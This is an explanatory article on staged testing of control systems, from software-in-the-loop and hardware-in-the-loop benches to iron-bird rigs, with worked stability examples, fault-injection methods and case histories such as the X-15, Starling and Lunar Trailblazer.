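# Testing between simulation and live use: hardware-in-the-loop, shadow mode and limited trials, for controllers and for AI plans

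## What a test ladder is and what each rung makes real

A test ladder is a series of test setups that takes a new control system from computer simulation to live operation. Each setup, or rung, has more real parts than the one before. Engineers begin with a model on a computer, then add the real code, real control hardware and whole real subsystems. After that they feed the new system live data without letting it act, and finally they give it a small share of real control. Makers of aircraft, missiles, cars and power equipment use test ladders because a fault can wreck the machine or kill people. Developers of AI agents now face a related problem, including with plans that an agent writes for one occasion and carries out once.

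### Controllers, plants and loops

A household thermostat is a simple controller, which is hardware or software that reads measurements and computes what to do next. It reads the air temperature and switches a boiler on or off. The boiler, radiators and rooms together form the plant, the thing under control. To actuate is to give a computed action real effect, as the thermostat does when it switches the real boiler. Once the boiler is on, the rooms warm, the thermostat reads a higher temperature, and it eventually switches the boiler off. This path from an action to a later measurement is feedback, and a test that includes it runs in a closed loop.

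A homeowner could test a new thermostat by hanging it beside the old one without wiring it to the boiler. The new thermostat reads the real temperature and issues commands, but the old one still controls the heating. The test is open-loop because the new thermostat's commands can't affect the temperature it reads next.

Some faults appear only when the loop is closed. For example, a house at 20 °C might cool by 1.5 °C an hour with the boiler off and warm at the same rate with it on. The new thermostat switches the boiler off at 20.1 °C and on at 19.9 °C. If the boiler's heat starts and stops reaching the room ten minutes late, the temperature overshoots each threshold by 0.25 °C, and the room swings between 19.65 and 20.35 °C. This swing would not occur while the thermostat was unconnected. The thermostat would give the correct command for every temperature it read, and the owner would discover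 the problem only after wiring it in.

### The seven rungs

Industries divide and name the rungs differently, and few projects use all seven. For example, an online shop has no hydraulics to test on a rig, and a space probe cannot fly a small part of its mission as a trial.

| Rung | What is real | What is simulated | Loop | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Nothing yet; the control method exists as a model | Controller and plant | Closed, inside a computer | Minutes of an engineer's time |
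| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The control code | The controller's hardware, the sensors and the plant | Closed, inside an ordinary computer | A correction to the code and another run |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The controller's hardware and the code on it | The plant and its sensor signals | Closed, in real time | Time on the bench, at worst a damaged controller |
| Integration rig (in aviation, an iron bird) | Whole subsystems: computers, wiring, actuators, hydraulics | The surroundings, such as airflow and the aircraft's motion | Closed, in real time | Broken parts and a rig out of use |
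| Shadow mode | The live plant, its data and the new controller | Nothing, but the new controller's actions go nowhere | Open | Engineers' time, as long as the new system stays isolated from the live one |
| Limited live trial | Everything, on a small share of cases or in a restricted range of conditions | Nothing | Closed | Real damage, within the limits of the trial |
| Full operation | Everything | Nothing | Closed | Real damage at full scale, and repairs to every unit in service |

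In software-in-the-loop testing, the control code and the simulated plant can share one computer. According to *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles* (2019), a run can go much faster than real time, but the code is not running on the processor and operating system it will have in the vehicle.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds that processor. IEEE's overview *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation* describes a physical controller connected to a computer that simulates the plant, generates realistic sensor signals and responds to the controller's commands. The simulation now has to run in real time. In automotive and aerospace work, it typically has between 0.1 and 1 millisecond to finish each step, because a late answer would add a delay that the real plant does not have. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes how the aircraft maker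 Embraer connected a real on-board computer and a real cockpit to a simulated fighter plane, and the pilot felt the computed forces through the control stick.

An integration rig joins many real parts. For its tests of electronic flight controls in the 1970s, NASA fitted a retired US Navy F-8 fighter with the actuators of the research aircraft and used a computer to simulate only the flight itself. Electrical power and hydraulic pressure came from the ground but, according to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire (DFBW) Iron Bird Simulator Cockpit*, entered at the same points as the engine-driven supplies in the research aircraft.

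Shadow mode moves testing out of the laboratory. The new controller receives live data and computes actions alongside the system in charge, but they don't take effect. In a limited live trial, the new controller does act, and there is some way to stop it.

### Fidelity for a question

The rungs in the table differ in kind as well as in how realistic they are. Fidelity is how closely a test setup behaves like the real system in the respects that matter for a given question, so the same setup can have high fidelity for one question and very low fidelity for another.

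The house above shows this with a one-line model. Let *T* be the room temperature in °C, let *u* be 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off, and let the air outside stay at 5 °C. The temperature then changes, in degrees per hour, at the rate

3*u* − 0.1(*T* − 5).

At 20 °C this comes to plus or minus 1.5, as before. The model has no ten-minute delay. It predicts that the boiler burns for about twelve hours a day, the same as in the house with the delay, but it predicts a temperature swing of 0.2 °C when the true figure is 0.7 °C. Modelling the walls in more detail would not correct the error in the temperature swing.

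Smith, Schilling and Wagner (1989), in *Simulation at Dryden Flight Research Facility From 1957 to 1982*, describe NASA's 1960s simulator for the X-15, an experimental rocket plane. Its cockpit did not move, and it had no high-quality view of the outside world and no way to imitate the heavy loads on the pilot's body. The engineers concluded that they didn't need these features because experienced test pilots could fill in the difference. But small details of the instrument panel mattered a good deal. One pilot had learned in the simulator to check the position of a needle without reading its value. The aircraft had a different instrument, and the flight missed its test conditions. On another flight, two switches were in each other's places compared with the simulator, and the pilot, meaning to turn off one of the control systems after re-entry, caught himself reaching for the auxiliary power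 unit's switch.

The right simulator speed depends on the purpose, and it is not always real time. Pilots of the lifting bodies, wingless aircraft that NASA flew into the 1970s, felt that events came faster in flight than in the simulator. Smith and colleagues report that running the simulator at one and a half times real time felt more realistic to the pilots. That setting suits pilot training but would invalidate a hardware-in-the-loop test, where the simulated plant has to keep time with the controller's own clock. Aviation regulators likewise approve a flight simulator at a level that fits particular uses.

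Whether a test needs feedback also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* (2022), a historical overview from the University of Maribor, gives the example of a simulated building shaken by measured earthquake motion. The building has no noticeable effect on the earthquake, so engineers can feed the recorded motion into the simulation without feedback and lose very little. A recording is less suitable for testing a controller, because a controller is meant to change what it measures.

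Hardware-in-the-loop testing and shadow mode cannot replace each other. On the bench, the controller's actions affect what happens next, but the simulation contains only what the modellers put there. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users as ways in which simulated driving differs from real driving, a difference researchers call the reality gap. Shadow mode uses real light and real traffic, but it cannot show the situations the new controller would have steered into, because another driver or program is steering.

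The unconnected thermostat in the house senses the afternoon sun and the draught from the kitchen door, but never its own overshoot, because it doesn't control the heating. A bench test produces the overshoot if the model includes the delay, but it includes the sun only if someone thought to model it. Each test can miss faults that the other would reveal, so a good result in one does not make up for skipping the other. Some faults appear only when the controller acts on its real surroundings. For example, if drivers behind an automated car react badly to its early braking, and no modeller foresaw this, the limited live trial is the first rung that can reveal the problem.

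### Why the order runs from cheap to costly

Tests on the lower rungs are cheap to repeat, and their failures hurt nobody. Higher up, both tests and failures become expensive. The first 37 flights of the HL-10, a lifting body, yielded a total of 2 hours and 20 minutes of usable data, according to Smith and colleagues. X-15 pilots eventually spent 100 to 200 times as long in the simulator as in the air. The problem is worse for missile interceptors. Expense and complexity limit them to a few real flight tests, according to *HWIL*, an article from the optical engineering society SPIE, although soldiers must be able to rely on the weapon.

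*Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* repeats one drone developer's figures from the 1990s. The company's first self-built simulator cost slightly over €100,000 and an identical second one about €25,000, while the drones it was developing cost millions, so preventing one crash would pay for the equipment. In *Hardware In The Loop Simulator in UAV Rapid Development Life Cycle*, Adiprawita, Ahmad and Semibiring (2007) argue that field trials are the dangerous part of developing a drone and that rigorous bench work beforehand reduces the danger.

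A fault also becomes more expensive to fix the later it is found. Suppose a programmer gives one term in the control code the wrong sign. In a software-in-the-loop run, the simulated aircraft tumbles, and the programmer corrects a line and runs it again. On an integration rig, the same error may drive a real actuator hard against its stop, and engineers then have to find out whether the code, the processor, the wiring or a valve caused it. After the repair, they must repeat the tests on the lower rungs. If the fault is found once the product is in service, they have to correct every unit.

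Faults are harder to diagnose on higher rungs because there are more possible causes and less data to examine. IEEE points out that engineers on a hardware-in-the-loop bench can record all the controller's internal signals along with the state of the simulated plant, which tests on a whole vehicle do not allow.

Some faults get past the lower rungs, and engineers then return to those rungs to study them. During one re-entry, the horizontal tail of the third X-15 began to oscillate, and the pilot stopped it by switching the automatic control system to another mode. NASA had a full ground mockup of the aircraft's controls, with real linkages, actuators and hydraulic lines. Smith and colleagues report that engineers attached strain gauges to the mockup's control surfaces and fed the readings back into the control system along with the computed gyroscope signals. They found that the controller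 amplified most strongly at 13 hertz, close to the tail's natural frequency. In flight, the tail's vibration had reached the gyroscopes through the aircraft's structure, and their signals had caused the controller to shake the tail further. During one ground test, a control surface broke off the mockup. The engineers designed a filter to block the 13-hertz signal and checked it on the same equipment.

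The mockup already had real hydraulics and actuators before that flight. But it evidently lacked a path from a vibrating tail to the gyroscopes, so it could not be used to answer this question until the engineers added one.

### Where the method came from

Engineers began putting real parts into simulations during the Second World War. At Peenemünde, the German army's rocket establishment, the engineer Helmut Hoelzer built a fully electronic analogue computer, a machine that represents quantities as voltages. *Helmut Hoelzer's Fully Electronic Analog Computer*, a synopsis of an article by the historian James Tomayko, dates it to 1941. Hoelzer also built a simulator for the A4 rocket, better known as the V2. Ulmann's *Von der Raketensteuerung zum Analogrechner* describes its layout, which would now be called hardware-in-the-loop. Electronic circuits solved the rocket's equations of motion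 and drove a motorised table that turned about one axis. Real gyroscopes from the rocket sat on the table and sensed its movement. Their signals went to a real control unit, whose steering commands went back into the equations.

After the war, the missile programmes adopted analogue computing on a large scale. In 1950 the US Navy made public Project Cyclone, for which the Reeves Instrument company ran a missile-modelling computer in New York, according to the Computer History Museum. The historian Vahrenkamp (2018) explains that analogue machines were attractive because they could simulate a missile or a rocket plane in real time, which the digital computers of the day could not do. Early analogue machines had errors of 1 to 5 per cent, which aircraft designers accepted because their own input data were no better. Size was a worse problem, since the largest installations took months to set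 up and their plug connections became unreliable.

NASA's early X-15 and lifting-body simulations ran on analogue computers with "varying degrees of flight hardware in the loop" (Norlin, 1995, *Flight Simulation Software at NASA Dryden Flight Research Center*). NASA Dryden also had four simulations of HiMAT, a remotely piloted research aircraft, each with a different amount of real hardware. *The Role of Simulation in the Development and Flight Test* (Evans and Schilling, 1984) lists uses ranging from design through qualification for flight to pilot training. This is already close to a test ladder as the term is used here.

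Car makers followed in the 1990s. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* reports that many of their research groups were then testing electronic control units against simulated engines and vehicles. Power electronics took longer because its circuits switch within microseconds, too fast for an ordinary processor to simulate. Simulation computers built on reprogrammable chips now update within nanoseconds, so motor drives and grid converters are tested this way too.

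## Testing the code and then the controller hardware against a simulated plant

The first three stages take a controller from equations to finished hardware while the plant stays simulated. Between software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers can add processor-in-the-loop testing, which runs the production code on the type of processor it will use in service but without the rest of the control unit.

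A motor-driven table that slides along a rail can show what each setup adds. The controller reads the table's position and commands a speed. Because the position is the running total of the speed, engineers say this plant integrates its input. The control law is proportional, so the commanded speed is the remaining distance times a gain *K* of 10 per second. With 5 mm to go, the table moves at 50 mm/s, and it slows as it approaches the target.

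### From the control law to the production code

In the model-only simulation, the control law and the plant are both equations. These runs expose design mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a requirement that the controller cannot meet. Simulation also makes it easy to search for failures. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (Formica, Pantelic and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller developed in 21 versions over eight months. A search program varied the target speeds, the timing and the slope of the road until the simulated car violated a requirement. It found a failing test for 14 of the versions, after an average of 3.8 attempts and about four minutes. The first version did not control the brakes, so when the driver set a lower speed, air resistance alone could not slow the car within the required 30 seconds. A later version braked at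 11.1 m/s², well above the comfort limit of 3.5 m/s².

Next, a programmer or a code generator turns the control law into production code. The code may behave differently from the model, because the model calculates with numbers of almost any size, while many small processors store whole numbers of limited length. Engineers check for differences with back-to-back testing. They record a set of inputs that covers normal operation, extreme values and every branch of the code. They feed these inputs to both the model and the code, compare the outputs at every time step, and investigate each difference larger than a tolerance fixed in advance.

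Suppose the table's code stores distances in hundredths of a millimetre. Rounding the position and the target can then change the remaining distance by up to 0.01 mm and the commanded speed by up to 0.1 mm/s, so a tolerance slightly above that is reasonable. If the code also stores the speed as a 16-bit number, it can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. For a move of 40 mm, the distance is 4,000 units, and multiplying by ten gives 40,000. This wraps round to −25,536, so the code commands 255 mm/s away from the target. Moves of up to 32.76 mm work correctly, so the code would pass a test set that contained only short moves.

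Engineers first compare the outputs of the model and the code in an open loop, using recorded inputs, because in a closed loop a harmless rounding difference changes the next input and the two runs slowly drift apart. They then close the loop to see how the code behaves with the simulated plant. Matching outputs don't show that the model is right, because if the designer put the wrong gain in it, the code will use the same gain.

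Closed-loop software tests can cover long periods of operation. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (Bell and D'Amico, 2025) describes work on VISORS, a telescope made of two small satellites that must stay aligned 40 metres apart. The simulator covered 20 hours of flight in under ten seconds. Runs with the same settings always gave the same result, so the developers could replay a rare crash until they understood it. In one case, the navigation software was written on the assumption that messages from the other satellite would arrive in the order they were sent. It crashed when the simulated radio link delayed one message until after the next had arrived.

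They found a memory fault in the same way. The navigation and control software was limited to 50 megabytes, and the simulator stopped the program whenever it tried to allocate more. This still happened occasionally in April 2024. The cause was a large table of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and storing only the nonzero ones reduced memory use to about a twentieth of the limit. Engineers often discover this kind of fault only on real hardware. The developers found it in a desktop simulation because they had modeled the satellite's memory, deliberately making the model more prone to fragmentation than a good real memory.

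### The same code on the target processor

A programmer might repair the sliding table's overflow by multiplying first and then limiting the result to 300 mm/s. This works on a desktop computer, where a typical compiler does the multiplication with 32-bit numbers, so 40,000 fits and the limit reduces it to 30,000. On a 16-bit processor, the result of the same line of code can wrap round to −25,536 before the limit applies, and the table then moves the wrong way. Engineers catch this by repeating the back-to-back test with the code compiled for the target processor and running on it.

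Running the code on the target processor also shows how long it takes. Bell and D'Amico ran their flight software on a desktop computer and on a small processor of the type the satellites would carry. A navigation step took an average of 0.344 milliseconds on the desktop and 23.5 milliseconds on the small processor. The longest step took 1.1 milliseconds on the desktop and 156 milliseconds on the small processor. In a control loop that repeats every 100 milliseconds, the small processor would finish an average step well within the limit, but the longest step would miss its deadline.

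Task order also matters. The table's controller may have one task that reads the position and another that computes the speed command, both running every 20 milliseconds. If the operating system runs them in the wrong order, each command uses the previous cycle's reading, which adds 20 milliseconds of delay to the loop. A desktop test that calls the two functions in the intended order would not reveal this delay.

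The VISORS team first tried the processor test after about 18 months of work and had the simulated mission running within a day. Seven of ten observations succeeded on the small processor and ten of ten on the desktop, a difference that Bell and D'Amico do not consider statistically significant. The smooth start is some evidence in favor of their simulator, but this was one project with three or four active developers, who had written the flight software to suit the simulator.

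Engineers without a board can run the compiled program on an emulator, which imitates the processor instruction by instruction. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 598 programming tasks for small control boards to coding agents based on eight AI models. When the agents had only the compiler to check their work, 99.7 per cent of their programs compiled, but 19.9 per cent of those failed on the emulated hardware. Successful compilation is weak evidence that a program works, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. On a sample of programs, the emulator and a physical board gave the same result in 98.3 per cent of cases, which suggests that emulation can replace much of the testing on real processors for small boards with common sensors.

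### How much delay a loop can bear

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the complete control unit is on the bench with its connectors, signal converters and data bus, the shared line on which units exchange messages. This can reveal new kinds of fault, such as a wire with the wrong polarity or a message with its bytes in the wrong order. A converter may also be too coarse. One that divides 400 mm of travel into 4,096 steps changes its reading in steps of about 0.1 mm, which makes the table's speed jump by 1 mm/s. The bus and the converters also add delay, which can make a sound control law unstable.

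To work out how much delay the table can tolerate, an engineer can imagine cutting the loop, sending in a sine wave at *ω* radians per second, and looking at what comes back.

The controller multiplies the wave by *K*. The plant integrates it, which divides its size by *ω* and makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. A total delay of *T* seconds adds a lag of *ωT* without changing the size. The returning wave therefore has *K*/*ω* times its original size and lags by π/2 + *ωT*.

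The controller subtracts the measured position from the target, which turns the wave upside down. A wave that has already lagged by half a cycle, or π radians, therefore lines up with the original and reinforces it. The decisive frequency is the one at which the wave returns at its original size, called the crossover. Here *K*/*ω* equals 1 when *ω* = *K*, and the lag at that point is π/2 + *KT*. As long as this is less than π, disturbances die out. The loop is therefore stable only if

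*KT* < π/2.

With *K* = 10 per second, the limit for *T* is π/20 seconds, or 157 milliseconds. The table below shows the delay in each setup, using invented but plausible figures.

| Setup | Delay it adds | Total delay *T* | *K* × *T* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal simulation | None | 0 ms | 0 | Stable |
| Code on the target processor | 30 ms for waiting and computing | 30 ms | 0.3 | Stable |
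| Control unit on the bench, with an actuator model that responds at once | 60 ms for signal conversion and the bus | 90 ms | 0.9 | Stable |
| The same bench with the real actuator or its measured delay | 80 ms for the actuator | 170 ms | 1.7 | Unstable |

At 170 milliseconds, the lag at crossover is about 187 degrees, just over half a cycle. By the loop's equation, *s* + *K*e^(−*sT*) = 0, the table swings back and forth every two thirds of a second, and each swing is about a quarter larger than the one before. This happens even though the control law has not changed and the code matches the model exactly.

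Reducing the gain to 9 would bring *KT* down to 1.53, just inside the limit, but the table would overshoot many times before it settled. Designers normally leave a larger margin. If they allow a lag of 120 degrees at crossover, the gain has to fall to about 3, which makes the table slower. They could have found all of this in a desktop simulation with a 170-millisecond delay, but only if they had known the delay. On the bench they can measure it and then add it to the model for all later tests.

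### Building the bench

To run in real time, the plant model needs a fixed time step. According to *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017), each step has to allow time to read inputs and write outputs as well as to calculate. Many desktop simulations shorten their steps when events become complicated, but a bench cannot. Engineers therefore choose a step short enough to capture the fastest behaviour that matters, and simplify the model until every step finishes in time. For the sliding table, whose swings last over half a second, a step of one millisecond is ample. The bench should log every late step, and engineers should discard any run in which late steps could have affected the result.

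Ordinary networks and operating systems don't guarantee this timing. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, connected one-tenth-scale cars to a virtual street through robot software that is not real-time. They report that the length of a time step was hard to determine, and that the usual remedy, taking the average, does not necessarily give precise predictions. Their simplest vehicle model also left out the tyres, inertia, friction and play in the mechanical parts. They trained a neural network on measurements from the real cars to improve the model.

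The bench then has to provide suitable signals on every connector. If the control unit exchanges only measurements and commands, voltages between about −10 and +10 volts are enough. To test a device that supplies or absorbs real power, such as a solar inverter, engineers add an amplifier between the device and the simulated grid. Control units often check their own wiring. A unit designed to drive a valve may report a fault if no current flows, so the bench needs a resistor or a coil in the valve's place.

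Simulated sensors need the noise and limits of the real ones. In the VISORS simulator, each spacecraft has a modeled GPS receiver. The receiver's noise follows the manufacturer's figures and varies with each GPS satellite's angle above the antenna's horizon. For the sliding table, the sensor model should round the position as the real converter does and limit it to the same range.

The readings also have to change during the test. Zhao and colleagues describe a program meant to switch a light sensor from visible to ultraviolet light and back. It wrote one wrong bit, and the sensor never left the visible mode. The program printed an ultraviolet reading of zero, as expected indoors, so the agent assumed the program was correct. The agent found the error when it set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero. Across all tasks, letting agents read the output of a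 running program raised the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Letting them change the inputs and inspect the hardware raised it by 4.9 to 14.7 points, depending on the model.

### Injecting faults

On a test bench, engineers can deliberately cause a fault and repeat it at the same point in a test as often as they like. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, connected a real automotive control unit, pedals and steering wheel to a simulated engine and vehicle. Their equipment altered messages in transit on the vehicle's bus, so they didn't have to change the control unit or the plant model. They first recorded a run without faults, called a golden run, and then compared each faulty run with it.

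A fault case specifies a place, a type and a time. Abboush and colleagues define eight types of sensor fault by how the false reading differs from the healthy reading *h*(*t*). The last column shows how each type applies to the sliding table.

| Fault | Reading the controller receives | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | *g* × *h*(*t*) | With *g* = 1.1 and a target of 100 mm, it stops at 91 mm |
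| Offset | *h*(*t*) + *b* | It stops *b* short of the target |
| Stuck | A constant | It runs at constant speed to the end of the rail |
| Delay | *h*(*t* − *τ*) | The delay *τ* counts towards the 157 ms limit |
| Noise | *h*(*t*) plus random variation | The speed varies by ten times the noise |
| Packet loss | *h*(*t*) or, at random, zero or nothing | A zero reading makes it lurch forward |
| Drift | *h*(*t*) plus a slowly growing error | It creeps away from the target |
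| Spike | *h*(*t*) plus a brief jump | It jerks once and recovers |

These tests check the safety functions. A controller that commands 100 mm/s while the position reading doesn't change has enough information to detect a fault, and it should stop the motor. Without fault injection, that code might first run during a real failure.

Fault injection also shows which manoeuvres depend most on good data. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, use a bench on which a workstation simulates traffic and sends camera images to an automated car's computer. The car completed 97 per cent of its overtaking manoeuvres with 1 per cent of the images missing, but only 55 per cent with 10 per cent missing. Success in following another vehicle fell only from almost 100 to 94 per cent. The researchers also flipped individual bits in the computer's processors. Errors in the control software did the most harm,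 because they went straight to the steering and brakes, while errors in the software that interprets images did the least.

Choosing and writing fault cases takes a lot of work, and both teams used language models for part of it. Abboush and colleagues had models read safety requirements and choose which sensors to disturb. The best, GPT-4o, scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that counts both missed and wrong choices, but a test engineer still decided when the fault should occur. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a model to write complete driving scenarios with faults. Ranking the manoeuvres by sensitivity gave the same order as with the hand-made tests, but the success rates differed somewhat. For example, overtaking with 10 per cent of images missing succeeded in 62 per cent of runs in the generated tests and 55 per cent in the hand-made ones. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model cuts the time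 to prepare a fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Bench time stays the same, so they expect a campaign of 1,000 runs to take a little under half as long in total.

### When the bench is wrong

The bench's equipment takes time to pass signals, which adds a delay that the real plant doesn't have. *Development of a Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed for Laboratory Performance Verification* (2023), on heating and cooling equipment for commercial buildings, divides this delay into communication with the hardware, communication between two programs, and the simulation itself. An action by the equipment also affects the simulated room only at the next time step. Rooms warm slowly, so this may do little harm. But suppose the sliding table's real loop is stable with a delay of 150 milliseconds, and the bench adds 10 milliseconds that make the loop unstable. The engineers would then reduce a gain that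 was fine for the real table.

Stiff contact is especially difficult. Before satellites dock in orbit, engineers can rehearse the contact with robots that carry the real docking parts while a computer calculates how the satellites would move. Because of the delay, the simulation applies the contact force late. The force is too weak while the parts press together and too strong while they move apart, so they separate faster than they should. For a spring of stiffness *k*, a short delay *τ* has the same effect as reducing the damping by *kτ*. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and damping of 20 N·s/m, a delay of 20 milliseconds cancels all the damping, and *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (2013) gives the same critical delay for those values. Zebenay, Boge and Choukroun (2014), in *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing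 of a Hybrid Docking Simulator*, warn that such a bench can even damage itself. Their robots were so stiff that contact ended before the robots had responded. The team solved this by combining a real flexible part with simulated flexibility.

Benches that exchange real electrical power have a similar weakness. *Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Approaches for Integrating Renewable Energy Sources* (2017) identifies loop delay as the most important disturbance to their stability and accuracy. Engineers can filter the returning signal or predict it a few steps ahead, but such corrections involve trade-offs. In *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025), the setting that keeps the bench stable over a wider range also makes it less accurate. However, *Hardware-Based Microgrid Coupled to Real-Time Simulated Power Grids* (2024) reports that delay had no significant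 effect on accuracy in its setup. Engineers can measure the delay by replacing the plant model with a direct connection and timing how long a signal takes to return. They can then compare the delay with the limit for the loop they want to test.

A hardware run can also change a test's verdict for reasons that have little to do with the controller. Formica and colleagues repeated their failing cruise-control tests on a driving simulator with real pedals and steering wheel, and some of the verdicts changed. The pedals and wheel added noise that did not average out to zero. The hardware setup also sampled every 10 milliseconds instead of every millisecond, which affected the calculated jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the acceleration jumps by 0.02 m/s² between two samples, the calculated jerk is 20 m/s³ at the faster rate, which fails the test's limit of 10, but 2 m/s³ at the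 slower rate, which passes.

The software run was also an imperfect reference. One version of the controller failed partly because numerical errors in the simulated car produced random spikes in the jerk. The team repeated on hardware only the tests that had failed in software, so the study did not measure how often a controller passes in software and fails on hardware. Repeating more tests would have been laborious, because starting and shutting down the simulator took ten minutes, someone had to check 45 signal channels by hand for every version, and a broken projector lamp took a few weeks to replace.

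Errors that the plant model shares with the controller are the hardest to find. If an engineer wrongly believes that a positive command turns a motor clockwise, and builds that belief into both the code and the plant model, the simulated motor will go to the right place however many times the test is run. It helps to have someone else build the plant model from measurements of the real equipment, without looking at the control code.

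### Faults that appeared only in orbit

Spacecraft failures show clearly what these tests miss, because engineers cannot bring the hardware back and must reconstruct each failure from the data they receive. In July 2023 NASA launched Starling, a group of four small satellites. In one experiment, the satellites used their star cameras to locate each other. Kruger, D'Amico and Hwang (2024) report in *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* that the navigation software crashed during its first experiments because it ran out of memory.

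The team had measured memory use before launch, but without realistic images. It had also built equipment that showed artificial star fields to a camera. But once the software was in the satellites, limited resources kept the team from feeding images into it, and most of its execution paths did not run. A second fault was that the time stamps on the camera images drifted from the satellite's main clock, by 0.4 seconds in one experiment. A satellite in orbit travels about 3 kilometres in that time, and the position estimates were strongly biased until the team corrected for the drift. Kruger and colleagues think that ground tests with simultaneous image and GPS data could have revealed it.

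Even the artificial images had been easier to process than the real ones. In orbit, the other satellites were much dimmer than expected, and sunlight entered the camera in ways that the simulation had not reproduced well. Software updates during the mission improved performance considerably, and the experiment achieved most of its goals. The Starling team could make these updates because the satellites kept working and stayed in contact.

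NASA launched the Lunar Trailblazer probe in February 2025 to map water on the Moon and lost contact a day later. According to NPR (2026), the mission cost $72 million, and its software had pointed the solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces this to a sign error. The flight code defined each panel's axis of rotation as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, so a positive angle meant anticlockwise in the code and clockwise in the hardware. The engineers had used the same wrong definition to calculate the panels' target angles for launch, and the mistake was also in Janus, a related spacecraft project that NASA had cancelled.

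A ground test had shown the panels turning clockwise, as the interface document required. Someone reported that the two panels turned in opposite directions, and the team closed the issue with a note that the flight commands allowed for this. Nobody tested the complete chain, from the final flight software to the movement of the real panels, although that test was on the list of those the project was not supposed to drop.

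Other faults then made recovery harder. A specialist had corrected the voltage at which the power system should protect itself, but the new value never reached the software, so the protection responded four times to an overvoltage that had not occurred. One of these responses failed to stop another command sequence, the two conflicted, and the main computer restarted. The engineers had not examined what happened when several sequences ran at once. The data also suggest that the processor was so busy that some tasks got no time to run. Apart from overflow, these are nearly all the kinds of fault that processor and hardware benches are meant to find, but the project had only enough money and time to test some of the demanding cases.

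The board judged that any single fault might have been recoverable with enough time. It also concluded that the missing panel test, if run, should have caught the sign error before launch. A simulation built on the same axis definition would probably have shown the panels facing the Sun. Exposing the error required using the final software to move the real panels and checking which way they turned.

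## Building and using an iron bird

Before an aircraft's first flight, its makers use an integration rig called an iron bird to check which way the real parts move. Real pumps supply pressure, and real actuators push against real loads. Spacecraft makers do similar work in integration laboratories, though often with less real hardware.

### What the rig contains

Engineers lay out the parts much as they are in the aircraft, because the layout affects how the parts behave. A longer hydraulic pipe loses more pressure, for example. The frame is usually open steelwork that gives technicians easy access, but some rigs use a retired airframe, as NASA's F-8 rig did. Many rigs also have a cockpit, so a pilot can fly the simulated aircraft with the real controls.

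When the pilot moves the stick, the flight computers command the actuators, which move the control surfaces. The simulation reads the surfaces' positions and calculates how the aircraft would respond. The rig's gyroscopes cannot sense a turn because the rig stands still, so the simulation also has to supply the signals they would send in flight.

In flight, the air pushes back against each control surface. On the rig, a second set of actuators imitates this force. MTS, a maker of test equipment, describes its system for the Gulfstream G650 business jet, which loads 12 control surfaces with 11 hydraulic actuators and one electric one. Each loading actuator has to follow a surface that the aircraft's own actuator is moving. If the surface moves at 100 mm/s and the loading actuator responds 2 milliseconds late, the loading actuator is 0.2 mm out of place. If the linkage between them has a stiffness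 of 5,000 newtons per millimetre, the force is then wrong by 1,000 newtons. The Gulfstream system is therefore designed to predict the movement. If the error grows too large, a safety device releases the hydraulic pressure from all the loading actuators at once, before they damage the rig.

### A campaign from the first part to the first flight

Work on a rig can begin long before all its parts exist. TAAC Aerospace Technologies and Turkish Aerospace have built iron birds for two military aircraft, the Hürjet trainer and the Kaan fighter. Staff of TAAC and its equipment supplier described the rigs in Aerospace Testing International in October 2025. Each component can be real or simulated. Engineers start with simulated components and add the real controllers and actuators one at a time, so if a working rig fails after they add an actuator, they know to check that change first.

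Engineers first run each system by itself. On the Turkish rigs, they measure how much flow the hydraulics need and how far the pressure drops, look for leaks, and test cold starts and the pressure ripple from the pumps. They retract and extend the landing gear, with its doors and locks, under realistic loads. They also briefly interrupt the electrical supply and see what happens when large loads switch on and off.

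Next, they close the loop through the flight simulation. They can run one channel of the flight-control computers alone or all the channels together. The fighter's rig can operate dozens of actuators at once.

Engineers then introduce failures. The rigs can produce short circuits, broken wires and badly timed messages on individual lines, and engineers can also shut down a whole hydraulic or electrical supply. If they stop a hydraulic pump during a simulated turn, they check whether the control surfaces still move fast enough, whether the computers identify the failed pump, and whether the pilot gets a warning in time to act on it. They repeat the test on the landing approach, where the failure may have a different effect because the flaps and landing gear also need pressure. They then do the same with a generator.

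Finally, pilots rehearse the planned first flight on the ground, from the checks before take-off to the landing. NASA also did this before later flights of the F-8. The settings for each flight came on a tape. Engineers tried each tape on the iron bird and presented the results to the review that cleared the aircraft to fly, according to Bairnsfather's *Man-Rated Flight Software for the F-8 DFBW Program*.

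The Turkish control systems accumulate thousands of hours on the rig before the first flight. The article includes no specific example of a fault caught on the rigs, so it is better evidence of what a modern test campaign covers than of how many faults it finds.

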